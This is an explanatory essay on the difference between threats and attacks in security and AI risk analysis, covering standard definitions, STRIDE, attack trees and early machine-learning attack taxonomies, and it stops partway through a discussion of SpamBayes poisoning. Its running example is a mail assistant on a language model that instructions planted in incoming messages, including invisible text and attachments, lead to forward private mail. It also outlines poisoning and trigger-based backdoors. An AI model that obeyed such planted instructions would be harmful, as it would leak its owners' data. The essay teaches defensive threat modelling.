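# Threats and attacks in AI risk analysis, and why a threat taxonomy can outlast particular attack techniques

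## What is the difference between a threat and an attack?

In computer security, a threat is a harm that could happen to a system, and an attack is a deliberate attempt to cause one. Engineers need the distinction because they have to plan defences before anyone has tried to break what they are building. They sort threats into categories, such as harm to the secrecy, correctness or availability of data, which can cover methods that nobody has found yet. Security teams also keep lists of past attacks. Many analysts expect the categories to stay useful for longer than the lists, and two decades of research on attacking machine-learning systems make it possible to check this.

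A company might connect an assistant to its mailbox. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue whatever text it receives. It reads incoming mail and can send replies without asking anyone. One threat is that an outsider obtains private mail. One attack is to send a message containing instructions that the assistant will mistake for its owner's orders, telling it to forward last month's correspondence. If the assistant forwards the mail, that is an incident. If it ignores the instructions, the attack has still taken place, but no incident has occurred. An incident can also happen without an attack, for example when the assistant sends a salary list to the wrong customer by mistake.

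### How the standard references define the two words

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (RFC 4949; Shirey, 2007) defines a threat as "a potential for violation of security". A threat exists whenever a person, circumstance, capability or event could cause harm. The glossary defines an attack as "an intentional act by which an entity attempts to evade security services" and violate the system's security policy. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the glossary but took no formal position on it.

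Shirey lists a second sense of "attack", the method used in an assault. The word can therefore mean either what somebody did to a particular mailbox on one occasion or the method they used. Calling the method a technique is clearer. When machine learning researchers publish "a new attack", they usually mean a technique, which they may have tried only on their own computers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a longer definition. Its 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines a threat as "any circumstance or event with the potential to adversely impact" an organisation, its assets, individuals or the nation through an information system. This can happen through unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service, which means making a system unavailable to the people who rely on it. NIST also distinguishes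 a threat event, which is what happens, from a threat source, which is whoever or whatever causes it.

The 2018 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 27000, as quoted by the consultancy Oneconsult, instead defines a threat as the "potential cause of an unwanted incident". Under Shirey's definition, the threat to the company is that its mail leaks, whereas under ISO's it is whatever might cause the leak. The difference matters because a list of causes easily becomes a list of particular people and methods, which is less likely with a list of possible violations. The 2018 text, reproduced in O'Reilly's *Terms and Definitions*, defines an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authority. In July 2026 ISO replaced that edition with *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), which is no longer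 a terminology document and defines only the terms it needs for its own overview.

Matt Bishop's textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science* defines the terms much as Shirey does. It defines a threat as a potential violation of security, which need not occur for the threat to exist, and attacks as the actions that could cause the violation.

### Attempts can fail, and accidents count

An attack is an attempt, so it can fail. The related standard ISO/IEC 27002:2022, in the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, defines an attack as a "successful or unsuccessful" attempt. The threat remains after an attack fails. Suppose the company finds forty messages with planted instructions in its logs, and the assistant obeyed none of them. The company has learned something about those attempts and the techniques behind them. This is stronger evidence of safety than an empty log would be,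 but it doesn't show that private mail is safe. The next sender may do something different, and an outsider who has never written to the company may already be guessing passwords.

An attack also requires intent, which a threat does not. Shirey divides threats into intentional ones, meaning the possibility of an attack by an intelligent adversary, and accidental ones, such as human error, equipment malfunction and natural disaster. He calls the event itself a "threat action", whether it is accidental or deliberate, and uses "attack" only for the deliberate kind.

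NIST gives the example of a server going offline, which could be caused by a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. This is one threat event with five possible sources, two of them hostile, and the source may matter little to the person harmed. A spare server on a separate power supply would help in most of these cases, while a filter against hostile traffic would help in only one. An analyst who started from known attacks might well buy the filter first.

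### From asset to risk

Several more terms connect a threat to the damage it may do. In the mail assistant they line up as follows.

| Term | Meaning | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Something of value that needs protection | The company's private mail |
| Security property | What has to stay true of the asset | Confidentiality: only authorised people read the mail |
| Threat | A potential violation of that property | An outsider obtains private mail |
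| Threat actor | The person, group or other source from which the threat comes | A competitor, a fraudster, a careless employee |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that an attack can use | The assistant may take text in a message for an instruction |
| Technique | The method of an attack | Planting instructions in a message |
| Attack | One deliberate attempt | The competitor sends such a message |
| Incident | An event in which security fails or harm occurs | The assistant forwards the mail |
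| Risk | Likelihood combined with the size of the harm | How probable a leak is this year, and what it would cost |

Confidentiality is one of the three traditional security properties. The others are integrity, meaning that nobody alters data or behaviour without authority, and availability, meaning that the system works when people need it.

NIST arranges most of these terms as a sequence. A threat source initiates a threat event, which exploits a vulnerability and causes harm. Risk depends on how likely this sequence is and how bad the harm would be. To estimate the likelihood, an organisation first judges how likely the event is to start, using the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets if the source is hostile, or past records and similar data if the event is an accident. It then judges how likely the event is to cause harm once begun, and combines the two estimates. NIST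 doesn't prescribe a formula for combining them.

A sender can hide instructions in text that the assistant can read but a person cannot see on the screen. If the company's engineers fix this vulnerability by stripping out all invisible text before the assistant gets the message, that technique stops working. But the mail is just as private, the competitor is just as curious about it, and the assistant still reads visible text and attachments, which can also carry instructions. The risk is lower, and the table's entries for vulnerability and technique need revision, but the entry for the threat stays the same.

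A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows how far the risk falls. Suppose mail can leak in three ways that are independent of each other. In a given year there is a 50% chance that somebody sends planted instructions and a 12% chance that they then work, which makes 6%. A stolen password leads to a leak with a probability of 3%, and a misdirected reply with a probability of 2%. The chance of at least one leak is

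1 − (0.94 × 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 10.6%.

If the fix cuts the chance that planted instructions work from 12% to 2%, the probability of the first route drops to 1% and the total to about 5.9%. Part of this gain may not last, because adversaries react to safeguards. They may wait, choose a less protected target, spend more resources or change their method, which NIST calls threat shifting. If the outsiders who used to plant instructions turn to passwords and double the probability of that route to 6%, the total rises again to about 8.8%.

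For the same reason, NIST is cautious about pairing each threat with a single vulnerability. One threat event may exploit several weaknesses, and some weaknesses can be exploited only after an intruder has used another. Analysts sometimes draw the alternatives as an attack tree, with the harmful outcome at the root and the ways of reaching it as branches, so that fixing one vulnerability removes one branch.

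Redesigning a system can do more than repairing it. NIST observes that an organisation without a database system runs no risk from SQL injection, a technique for inserting malicious commands into database queries. Similarly, the company could remove the assistant's ability to send anything. Planted instructions could then no longer make it send mail to a stranger, however well they were phrased. The password thief would be unaffected, so the threat to the mail would remain, but one whole family of attack routes would be closed.

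### The main families of attack on machine-learning systems

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. During inference, the trained model produces outputs from new inputs, and its parameters stay fixed. An attacker can interfere at either stage, and most common names for attacks indicate the stage and what the attacker does there.

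- **Evasion** happens at inference. The attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output, as when a fraudster rewords a message until the company's spam filter lets it through.
- **Poisoning** usually happens in training. The attacker alters the training data, or the model itself, so that the resulting system misbehaves. Somebody who can get junk mail marked as legitimate in the filter's training examples can teach the filter to accept it.
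- A **backdoor** is a hidden behaviour that an attacker places in a model, often by poisoning. The model works normally until a trigger of the attacker's choosing, perhaps an odd phrase, appears in the input.
- **Membership inference** is finding out whether a given record was in a model's training data. If the company had trained its assistant on old mail, an outsider might use the assistant's answers to work out whether one particular letter was among it.
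- **Prompt injection** is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The planted message is a case of it.

All five are groups of techniques, and none determines which threat the attacker is pursuing. Prompt injection can make the assistant leak mail, which violates confidentiality, or confirm an order that nobody placed, which violates integrity. It can also make the assistant delete every message it reads, which makes the mailbox unusable. Conversely, an outsider who wants private mail could try prompt injection, a backdoor or a stolen password. All three leaks would count as information disclosure in STRIDE, Microsoft's set of six threat categories, but a catalogue arranged by technique would have three separate entries. An analyst could know every entry in such a catalogue and still lack a list of what the company stands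 to lose.

### Hazards and incidents in AI policy

Writers on AI policy make a similar distinction in different terms. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than thirty frameworks, standards and legal instruments and found that most defined incidents by potential harm, actual harm or both. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, which Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote for the OECD, uses separate terms for actual and potential harm. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident.

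Both definitions cover the same four kinds of harm: damage to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Each term also has a "serious" grade. The level above a serious incident is an AI disaster, which disrupts a whole community and may exceed its ability to cope.

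A hazard only partly corresponds to a threat. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, so a planted message that the assistant almost obeyed would be a hazard in their scheme and a failed attack in Shirey's. They have no separate word for an attack because their definitions don't depend on intent; "use" of a system includes misuse, whether deliberate or not. Security analysts also ask what could happen to a system and its owner, whereas the OECD asks what an AI system could do to people and their surroundings. If the assistant sent a customer false and damaging claims about a third person without any intruder's involvement, that would be an AI incident, though most security analysts would hesitate to call it a breach. A thief who copied the assistant's model and never ran it would clearly have caused a security incident, but one that fits the OECD's definition poorly. The leak of private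 mail fits both vocabularies, which is one reason people who use them can misunderstand each other for some time without noticing.

### Loose usage

Few people use these terms as defined, and even those who write the definitions don't always follow them. Shirey complains that writers frequently say "threat" when they mean a vulnerability or an event that has already happened. In its remark about databases, NIST refers to "the threat of SQL injections", although SQL injection is a technique and the threat is the harm it might do to the data.

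"Threat" very often means the actor. One definition from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the German research organisation Fraunhofer reproduces, describes a person or group with the motive, intention and ability to do deliberate harm. Another definition in the same set is nearly identical to ISO's, which is a potential cause of an unwanted incident. Shirey records a related military sense, a hostile party's ability and intent to subvert a system, but advises against using it in Internet documents. The archivists of InterPARES Trust, in the dictionary entry *threat*, take the word to imply malice and exclude accidents. They disagree on this with NIST, whose definition they quote on the same page.

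Published lists of threats show the same mixture. InterPARES Trust also records nine "critical threats" to cloud computing that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ranked in 2013. Data breaches, data loss and denial of service are harms, which makes them threats in the strict sense. Account hijacking and abuse of cloud services are things an attacker does. Insecure programming interfaces and shared technology issues are weaknesses, malicious insiders are actors, and insufficient due diligence is a failing of the customer's management. Other lists with "threats" in the title consist almost entirely of techniques. A list's title is therefore a poor guide to how long the list will stay useful. Better engineering could make the entry on insecure interfaces obsolete within a few years, but data breaches will belong on the list as long as companies store data that others want.

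## How is a threat taxonomy built, and why might it outlast the attacks it covers?

By 1975 security specialists were sorting violations into categories that did not depend on the intruder's method. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) adopted three such categories in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Unauthorised information release means somebody reads stored information without permission and takes advantage of it. Unauthorised information modification means somebody changes stored information without permission, possibly without seeing it. Unauthorised denial of use means an intruder keeps an authorised user from reading or changing information. Their examples of denial of use include crashing the system and firing a bullet into the computer, techniques that have almost nothing in common except their effect on the user.

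Saltzer and Schroeder explain "unauthorised" as contrary to the wishes of whoever controls the information, so an analyst can't apply the categories until somebody has decided who is entitled to what. Suppose a manager asks the mail assistant to forward last month's correspondence to the company's lawyers. The assistant performs the same operations as when a planted message makes it forward the correspondence to a competitor, but only the leak to the competitor is a violation. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, which they regard as the biggest complication in a general-purpose system.

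### STRIDE and the four threat consequences

Microsoft adopted a longer set of categories in 1999. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) described six categories, whose initials spell STRIDE. The company's Security Task Force recommended that every product team work through them while designing a product.

| Category | Meaning | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Passing as a valid user or resource | A stranger writes to the assistant under the manager's name |
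| Tampering | Changing data without authority, in storage or in transit | Somebody alters the bank details in a stored invoice |
| Repudiation | Doing something forbidden and being able to deny it | An employee has a complaint deleted, and no log shows who asked |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to people who should not see it | An outsider obtains private mail |
| Denial of service | Making a system temporarily unavailable or unusable | A flood of long messages keeps the assistant busy all day |
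| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that the user should not have | An outside sender gets the assistant to act with the manager's rights |

Kohnfelder and Garg gave examples under each heading, but sensibly told their readers to understand the threats and not worry about learning every example. Their examples include password files in Windows 95 and 98 and rogue ActiveX controls, small programs that a web page could run in Microsoft's browser. A reader today would have to replace many of the examples but could keep the headings. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a chapter of a university course text, does more or less this and still presents the six categories. This shows that people find STRIDE teachable after a quarter of a century, but not that it helps them find flaws, which researchers have studied by watching analysts use it.

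According to *20 Years of STRIDE*, a retrospective on Adam Shostack's website, the memo appeared in an internal Microsoft journal on 1 April 1999, and the public could not read it for more than a decade. It is easy to misdate because the copy now in circulation has the 1999 date at the top and a 2009 copyright line at the bottom.

A year later, Shirey's first *Internet Security Glossary* (2000) divided security violations into four "threat consequences". Disclosure occurs when someone gains access to data without authorisation. Deception occurs when an authorised person or program accepts false data as true. Disruption interrupts or prevents the correct operation of a system, and usurpation gives an unauthorised party control of its services or functions. Shirey kept all four in the 2007 edition.

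Under each consequence, Shirey lists the kinds of event that can produce it and marks the accidental ones. Disclosure, for instance, may come from exposure, interception, inference or intrusion, and exposure includes human error. "Malicious logic", his term for hostile code such as viruses and Trojan horses, appears once under deception, twice under disruption and once under usurpation. Shirey repeats it because the same kind of code can impersonate a useful program, disable a component, corrupt data or carry out functions that nobody authorised.

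The three sets of categories correspond roughly as follows.

| Three violations (1975) | STRIDE (1999) | Four consequences (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Information release | Information disclosure | Disclosure |
| Information modification | Tampering | Divided among deception, disruption and usurpation |
| Denial of use | Denial of service | Disruption |
| No separate category | Spoofing | Deception |
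| No separate category | Repudiation | Deception |
| No separate category | Elevation of privilege | Usurpation |

Secrecy, correctness and availability are recognisable throughout, though correctness is scattered in the last column. The boundaries between categories are less consistent. Saltzer and Schroeder count unauthorised use of a proprietary program as information release, while Shirey puts theft of service under usurpation. STRIDE also mixes harms with steps towards harm. A stranger who passes as the manager has not yet damaged anything, and most companies would care mainly about what the impersonation lets him do next. Shirey treats spoofing, tampering and repudiation as threat actions, one or two levels below the consequences they lead to. By that standard, those three STRIDE headings are closer to the attacker's methods than the other three, although all six are still far more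 general than any particular technique.

### A tree for the mail assistant

Unlike these lists, a tree can relate a threat to the ways of carrying it out. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, attributes the first threat tree to Weiss and describes the general method as starting from a feared event and working out its causes. The best-known version is in Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999). He had described the same structure in a December 1998 patent, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*.

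In Schneier's version the root is the attacker's goal, and two kinds of node connect it to the techniques at the leaves. An OR node offers alternatives, any one of which is enough. An AND node consists of steps that the attacker must complete together. For the company's mail, a small tree might look like this:

- An outsider obtains private mail (OR)
  - The outsider makes the assistant send it (AND)
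    - Plant instructions that the assistant will follow (OR)
      - in visible text
      - in invisible text
      - in an attachment
    - Open an anonymous account to receive the mail
  - The outsider logs in as an employee (OR)
    - Guess a password
    - Trick an employee into revealing one
  - The outsider bribes an employee to copy it

Analysts can attach a value to each leaf and carry the values upwards. If the values are costs to the attacker, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children. Suppose, with invented figures, that instructions which work cost $5,900 to develop in visible text, $900 in invisible text and $3,900 in an attachment, and that the anonymous account costs $100. Making the assistant send the mail then costs $900 + $100 = $1,000. If the cheapest way to a password costs $3,000 and a bribe costs $20,000, the value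 at the root is

min(1,000; 3,000; 20,000) = $1,000.

After the engineers strip out invisible text, the cheapest way to plant instructions is in an attachment, and that branch now costs $4,000. The root rises only to $3,000, because passwords are now the cheapest route. A year later, somebody publishes a way to plant instructions in calendar invitations for $400. The analyst adds a leaf, and both the branch and the root fall to $500.

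The wording at the root of the tree has stayed the same while its value has changed twice, and the cost of robbing the company has just fallen to a sixth of what it was. Schneier tells analysts to recalculate the tree whenever somebody discovers a new vulnerability, so an old analysis needs updating even when the threat it covers has not changed.

The nodes in the middle of the tree go out of date at their own rate. The tree had no branch for making the assistant send mail until the company installed the assistant, and that branch would disappear if the company removed the assistant's ability to send. One of Schneier's own trees starts from the goal of reading a message encrypted with PGP, an e-mail encryption program, and lists Back Orifice, a Trojan horse of the period, among the means. That tool is now dated, but recording what someone types is still a way to get a passphrase.

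Starting at the root also changed what Schneier thought worth fixing. PGP users argued about the length of their encryption keys, but once he had listed the other ways to read a message, such as capturing the screen while the recipient reads it, key length seemed about the least important factor. He illustrates threat shifting with the example of a safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can switch to another method, presumably hiring thugs to threaten that person.

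Trees built from attackers' goals leave out accidents. An employee who mistakenly sends the salary list to the wrong customer has no place in such a tree, because the mistake isn't any attacker's goal. An analyst who instead uses a feared event as the root, such as disclosure of the salary list, can easily add the mistake as a branch.

### The argument for durability

With categories and techniques in separate places, the argument that categories last longer takes five steps.

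1. An analyst defines a class of techniques by the property they would violate and the access they require. For the company, one such class contains every way in which a person who can only send it messages might obtain private mail. Call this class *C*. Its definition mentions no technique, so a method that nobody has yet thought of is already a member if it fits.
2. A successful attack shows that at least one member of *C* works.
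3. A claim that the mail is safe from such people is a claim that every member of *C* fails.
4. Testers can try only a finite list *L* of techniques from *C*. All of them may fail while something outside the list succeeds.
5. A defence specified as "stop everything in *L*" may therefore be incomplete after the next publication. A defence specified as "stop everything in *C*" has the right aim both before and after it.

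An attack shows that *t* succeeds for some *t* ∈ *C*, while security requires that *t* fails for all *t* ∈ *C*. One success therefore disproves a claim of security, which no number of failed attacks can prove. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same point in 1975 when they called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement". They wrote that showing a system meets it would mean demonstrating that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. They also warned that concentrating on a few protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can produce false confidence in the whole system.

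The tree gives the same result in money. Schneier concedes that an analyst may always have forgotten an attack. If the leaf costs are correct, the cheapest route on the tree is the minimum over the techniques in *L*, and the attacker's true cheapest route is the minimum over all of *C*. A minimum over part of a set can't be lower than the minimum over the whole set:

min over *L* ≥ min over *C*.

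Omitting a leaf can therefore only make the system look safer than it is, which is a good reason to distrust a reassuring figure at the root.

The argument concerns what a defence has to achieve, and that requirement can be correct even if nobody meets it for decades. The argument doesn't show that a defence against all of *C* exists. Researchers have proved that some defences work against every attack in certain narrow classes of attack on machine-learning models, but for many other classes nobody has such a proof.

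### Exhaustive by logic, or only by experience

The first step needs classes that cover every case. For the attacker's access, we can get them by asking whether he can alter the data a model learns from and whether he can send inputs to the finished model. Each answer is yes or no, so there are four cases. With the mail assistant, a stranger who has an e-mail address can send inputs but can't alter the training data. A contractor who labels old messages for training but can't write to the assistant can alter only the data. A dishonest employee on the development team may be able to do both. Someone who has only found an old laptop in a skip can do neither, though he may still read any mail stored on it.

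No future discovery will produce a fifth case, because "can" and "cannot" cover every possibility. A new technique must work in one or more of the four. This is the most secure part of the argument that the taxonomy will last. It takes little work to achieve, but adding detail quickly multiplies the cases. With *k* yes-or-no questions there are 2*ᵏ* cases, so ten questions produce 1,024, too many to go through in a design meeting. The questions also hide differences of degree. A contractor who can change one training example in a million and one who can change half of them both "can alter the training data", but the company would worry much more about the second.

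Categories of harm have weaker support. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that specialists had found it useful to divide violations into release, modification and denial of use, but they didn't prove that these three cover every violation. Repudiation, for example, doesn't fit easily. If an employee orders goods through the assistant and later denies it, nobody has released information, altered it or blocked access to it. One could treat the missing record as a kind of damaged data, but stretching the categories this way makes them less useful for telling violations apart.

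Kohnfelder and Garg's memo also has a section on further threats after its six STRIDE categories. These include administrators who turn against their employer, software from a trusted supplier that sends users' personal details back to the supplier, violations of intellectual property, and physical access to the machine. Some of these could fit a STRIDE category, since the supplier's software, for example, discloses information. But Kohnfelder and Garg evidently thought that a team working through the six categories might miss these threats or find no remedy for them in software. Lists of harms are only as complete as the experience they draw on, so it's reasonable to expect additions.

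### "Something bad happens" never expires

A threat taxonomy can outlast particular attacks and still be useless. A category called "something bad happens" covers every possible attack and never needs revision, but it doesn't help an engineer. A list of techniques can be made just as permanent by adding a catch-all entry, so that "invisible text" becomes "invisible text, and everything else". This is a serious objection to judging a taxonomy by its durability alone, because a set of categories can be logically complete without being something anyone can act on.

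The usual answer is that a good category leads an analyst to a place in the system and a type of control. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) gives an example in which an analyst looks at the data flowing from a web server to a browser and asks whether it matters if an attacker can view it. If it does, the threat is information disclosure, and the remedy is a confidentiality control, such as access rules or encryption. The analyst chooses a particular control, then moves on to the next category and the next part of the diagram. The analyst can do all of this without knowing how an eavesdropper would get at the data.

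Microsoft called this procedure "STRIDE per element". *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes it as a practical method for non-experts, based on diagrams of how data moves through a product. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) helps people identify threats from such a diagram. It came from an employee who had noticed that terms he had used for years were often new to developers and testers. People who are new to these terms don't know a catalogue of attacks from memory, and a question they can answer about their own product is more useful to them than a list they can't interpret.

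A simple diagram of the mail assistant has four elements: incoming messages, the stored mailbox, the assistant itself and outgoing messages. Applying each of the six categories to each element gives at most 24 questions, some of which will be pointless. For example, applying "information disclosure" to outgoing messages raises the question of whether private mail could leave by that route. The company might then limit the addresses the assistant can write to, or have a person approve each message. A category as vague as "something bad happens" would not suggest either defence. Both defences would have made sense before anyone published a planted-instruction technique.

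The reply works up to a point. Suppose the company reads "confidentiality controls", encrypts the connection to the mailbox and restricts who may open it. Both measures are sound, but a planted message defeats them because the assistant is allowed to open the mailbox and receives the mail decrypted. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, the assistant is a legitimate user, even though it is software. An analyst has to understand that the assistant may treat text in a message as an instruction before they can see that the control belongs on the outgoing side. Someone might work that out by thinking hard about the design, but most people would learn it from an attack.

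A threat category can show where a system is vulnerable even when no adequate control exists. Kohnfelder and Garg admit that some kinds of denial of service are very hard to prevent, and accept that a team may reasonably leave them unaddressed if it explains why. They also write that Microsoft's products can do very little about an administrator who turns rogue. In such cases the category leads to a documented gap instead of a type of control. That is still better than an unnoticed gap, and customers can respond with their own policies.

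The longer a threat category lasts, the less useful it tends to be. "Harm" will outlast more specific categories, but it is the least helpful. "Instructions hidden in white text on a white background" is immediately useful to whoever writes the filter, but may be obsolete within months. "An outsider obtains private mail through outgoing messages" lies between the two, and it will stay usable for as long as the company sends messages and has private mail to protect.

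### The cost of abstraction

Working at that middle level has several drawbacks for an analyst. A category has no probability attached, and it doesn't help the company decide whether to spend this month's budget on passwords or on planted instructions, whereas even a rough tree with costs on its leaves does. A mail server can search for a known string of text but not for "information disclosure". Testing is also awkward, because the tester must first choose a technique, and a ticked box beside a category doesn't show whether the team thought about it for five minutes or five weeks.

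Sorting threats by harm creates extra work when a weakness is well understood and has a standard fix, because the same weakness can fall under several headings. Kohnfelder and Garg's memo lists the buffer overrun, an error in which a program accepts more data than it has reserved memory for, under four of the six headings. An intruder can use it for tampering, information disclosure, denial of service or elevation of privilege. A team going through STRIDE in order would meet the same error four times, while a catalogue entry headed "buffer overrun" would describe it once and lead straight to the fix.

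Abstraction also leaves analysts the hard work of imagining specific techniques. Schneier advises people to draw a tree, give it to somebody else to extend, and repeat the process, possibly for months. He says the work takes practice and a certain mindset. A team can easily write the root in an afternoon, but the tree will lack any technique the team fails to imagine. This is presumably why Kohnfelder and Garg supplied dozens of examples.

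### Ranum and "enumerating badness"

One argument for durable categories is that the alternative, listing individual attacks, works poorly. In his 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Marcus Ranum includes "enumerating badness", by which he means listing all the bad things one knows about and then detecting or blocking them. He argues that this was reasonable when there were only 15 or so well-known ways to break into a network. By the time he wrote, a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and industry analysts estimated that between 200 and 700 new hostile programs, exploits and the like appeared every month, or at least 2,400 a year. By contrast, Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs installed on his own computer.

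He therefore proposes listing the 30 and letting nothing else run. In his view, a product shows the characteristic symptom of the problem if it needs regular updates to its list of attacks or lets through a new worm. He is equally critical of people who study attack techniques for a living, since their knowledge goes out of date once everyone has patched the hole.

The principle was already forty years old. Saltzer and Schroeder, who recommend basing access "on permission rather than exclusion", trace it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Their reason is better than the arithmetic about viruses because it concerns designers' mistakes. If a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, a user complains and the designer corrects it, but if the designer forgets to forbid something harmful, the system goes on working and nobody may notice until an intruder does. Ranum reports that one of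 his clients, in electronic banking, wanted to recognise and divert known attacks on its website. He persuaded the client to divert every request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses, and he says the site held up well, though this is only one site, described by the consultant who advised it.

Ranum's comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of his approach. A vendor compiles the list of 75,000 viruses once and sells it to millions of customers. The list of 30 programs covers only one computer, so every owner would have to draw up and maintain a separate list. Ranum anticipates the objection that a large company could never do this, and answers that a chief technology officer who doesn't know what the company's technology is doing should not have the title. That answer is unsatisfying for somebody with 20,000 employees.

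A harder problem is that permitted programs can do harm. Kohnfelder and Garg had noted six years earlier that macros, small programs inside Office documents, could leak data. Macros run inside an application that almost anyone would include in a list of 30 permitted programs. The mail assistant is a clearer example, because the company installed it on purpose and wants it to read messages from strangers. Nobody can list all the legitimate messages a customer might send.

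Ranum recommends a list of permitted behaviour, not a threat taxonomy, and his argument against lists of attacks doesn't by itself support sorting threats into categories. But the two approaches fit together in the mail assistant, where the company can list good actions even though it can't list good messages. A list of approved recipients would keep the assistant from sending the archive to a stranger, whichever technique the stranger used, but it would still let the assistant send a false order confirmation to a customer on the list. An analyst who considered only disclosure would probably stop at the list of recipients. If the analyst also considered tampering, they would see that the company needs a rule about what the assistant may confirm.

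## Did the early machine-learning taxonomies have a place for attacks found later?

STRIDE and its relatives apply to computer systems of every kind. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed categories specifically for programs that learn from data. Most of the attacks that machine-learning security researchers now discuss were discovered later. Nearly all of them fit somewhere in the scheme, though often only because later writers broadened its terms. The scheme had no place for attacks that extract private information, or for people who get a model to do what its owner forbids.

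### Three axes and eight cells

Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley had security filters in mind. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion. A spam filter does much the same for mail. Both can produce false negatives, which are harmful items they let through, and false positives, which are harmless items they block.

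They sorted attacks on these programs along three axes.

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters the training process through influence over the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished filter, for example by sending it inputs and watching its decisions.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful items classified as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, of both kinds, that the system becomes "effectively unusable".
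- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one item or a small set of items. In an indiscriminate attack almost any error of the right kind will do.

Three axes with two values each give eight cells. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) later illustrated them with examples from spam.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless messages built from the words of a future spam, so that the filter learns to accept it | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail |
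| Exploratory | Reword a spam until the filter lets it through | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox |

Each entry has a targeted and an indiscriminate version. For example, a spammer may need to get one particular advertisement past the filter, or may be satisfied with getting any of several through.

Barreno and colleagues call the cells classes of attack, but they define them by access and damage, which makes them threat categories in the sense used so far. The influence axis can classify every future attack because it rests on a yes-or-no question, while the violation axis is only a list of harms, which may be incomplete. Barreno and colleagues acknowledged that specificity is a continuous scale, and they claimed only "at least" eight classes.

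The exploratory availability cell looks weak even in Barreno and colleagues' own table. Its example, a flood of bounced messages, would overwhelm an inbox that had no filter. The researchers found few attacks of this kind on the learning part of a system, and suspected that someone who wants to deny service and can't reach the training data has easier ways to do it.

### The attacker–defender game

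An overlapping group of researchers, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, expressed the scheme as a game with four steps.

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm *H*.
2. The attacker, who may know *H*, chooses one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the inputs that the finished filter will receive.
3. The defender collects the training data, including whatever the attacker has put there, and the algorithm produces a filter *f* from it.
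4. The filter labels a new set of items, which the attacker may also have corrupted. Comparing each prediction *f*(*x*) with the true label *y* shows how well it did.

The influence axis describes what the attacker can corrupt. In an exploratory attack he can corrupt only the new items, while in a causative attack he can also corrupt the training data and coordinate both kinds of corruption. The other two axes describe which errors he wants. In an integrity attack he wants false negatives, and in a targeted attack he wants errors on only a few items.

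The 2010 version attaches a cost to the outcome. If *E* is the set of new items, the defender's total cost is

Σ *C*(*x*, *f*(*x*), *y*), summed over all (*x*, *y*) in *E*.

The defender might assign a loss of 1 to a missed advertisement and 50 to a blocked customer order. Because he moves first, he needs an algorithm that keeps the total loss low whatever procedures the attacker then picks. This is a mathematical version of the durability argument's requirement that every member of a class must fail.

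The formula also shows the limits of the scheme, because it depends only on items and their labels. An attacker who uses the filter's answers to work out what was in the training data adds nothing to the total if all those answers are correct. The formula can cover an attacker who makes the filter spend a minute on every message only if *C* is stretched to depend on how long *x* takes to process.

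### How the scheme led to an attack on SpamBayes

Almost all of spammers' known methods against filters belonged in the exploratory integrity cell. Spammers disguised suspicious words or added innocent ones, and researchers had studied both tactics in detail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues instead used causative availability attacks against SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads.

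In their scenario, an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps every week, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can send the organisation mail and write anything in the message body, but has little control over the headers. The organisation always correctly labels his messages as spam. He wants the filter to block legitimate mail. If it blocks too much, the victim will probably switch it off and see the attacker's advertisements. An attacker competing for a contract might instead want his rivals' bids to disappear.

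SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 and 1, where a high score indicates spam. The raw score of a word *w* is

*P*(*w*) = *N*ₕ*N*ₛ(*w*) / (*N*ₕ*N*ₛ(*w*) + *N*ₛ*N*ₕ(*w*)).

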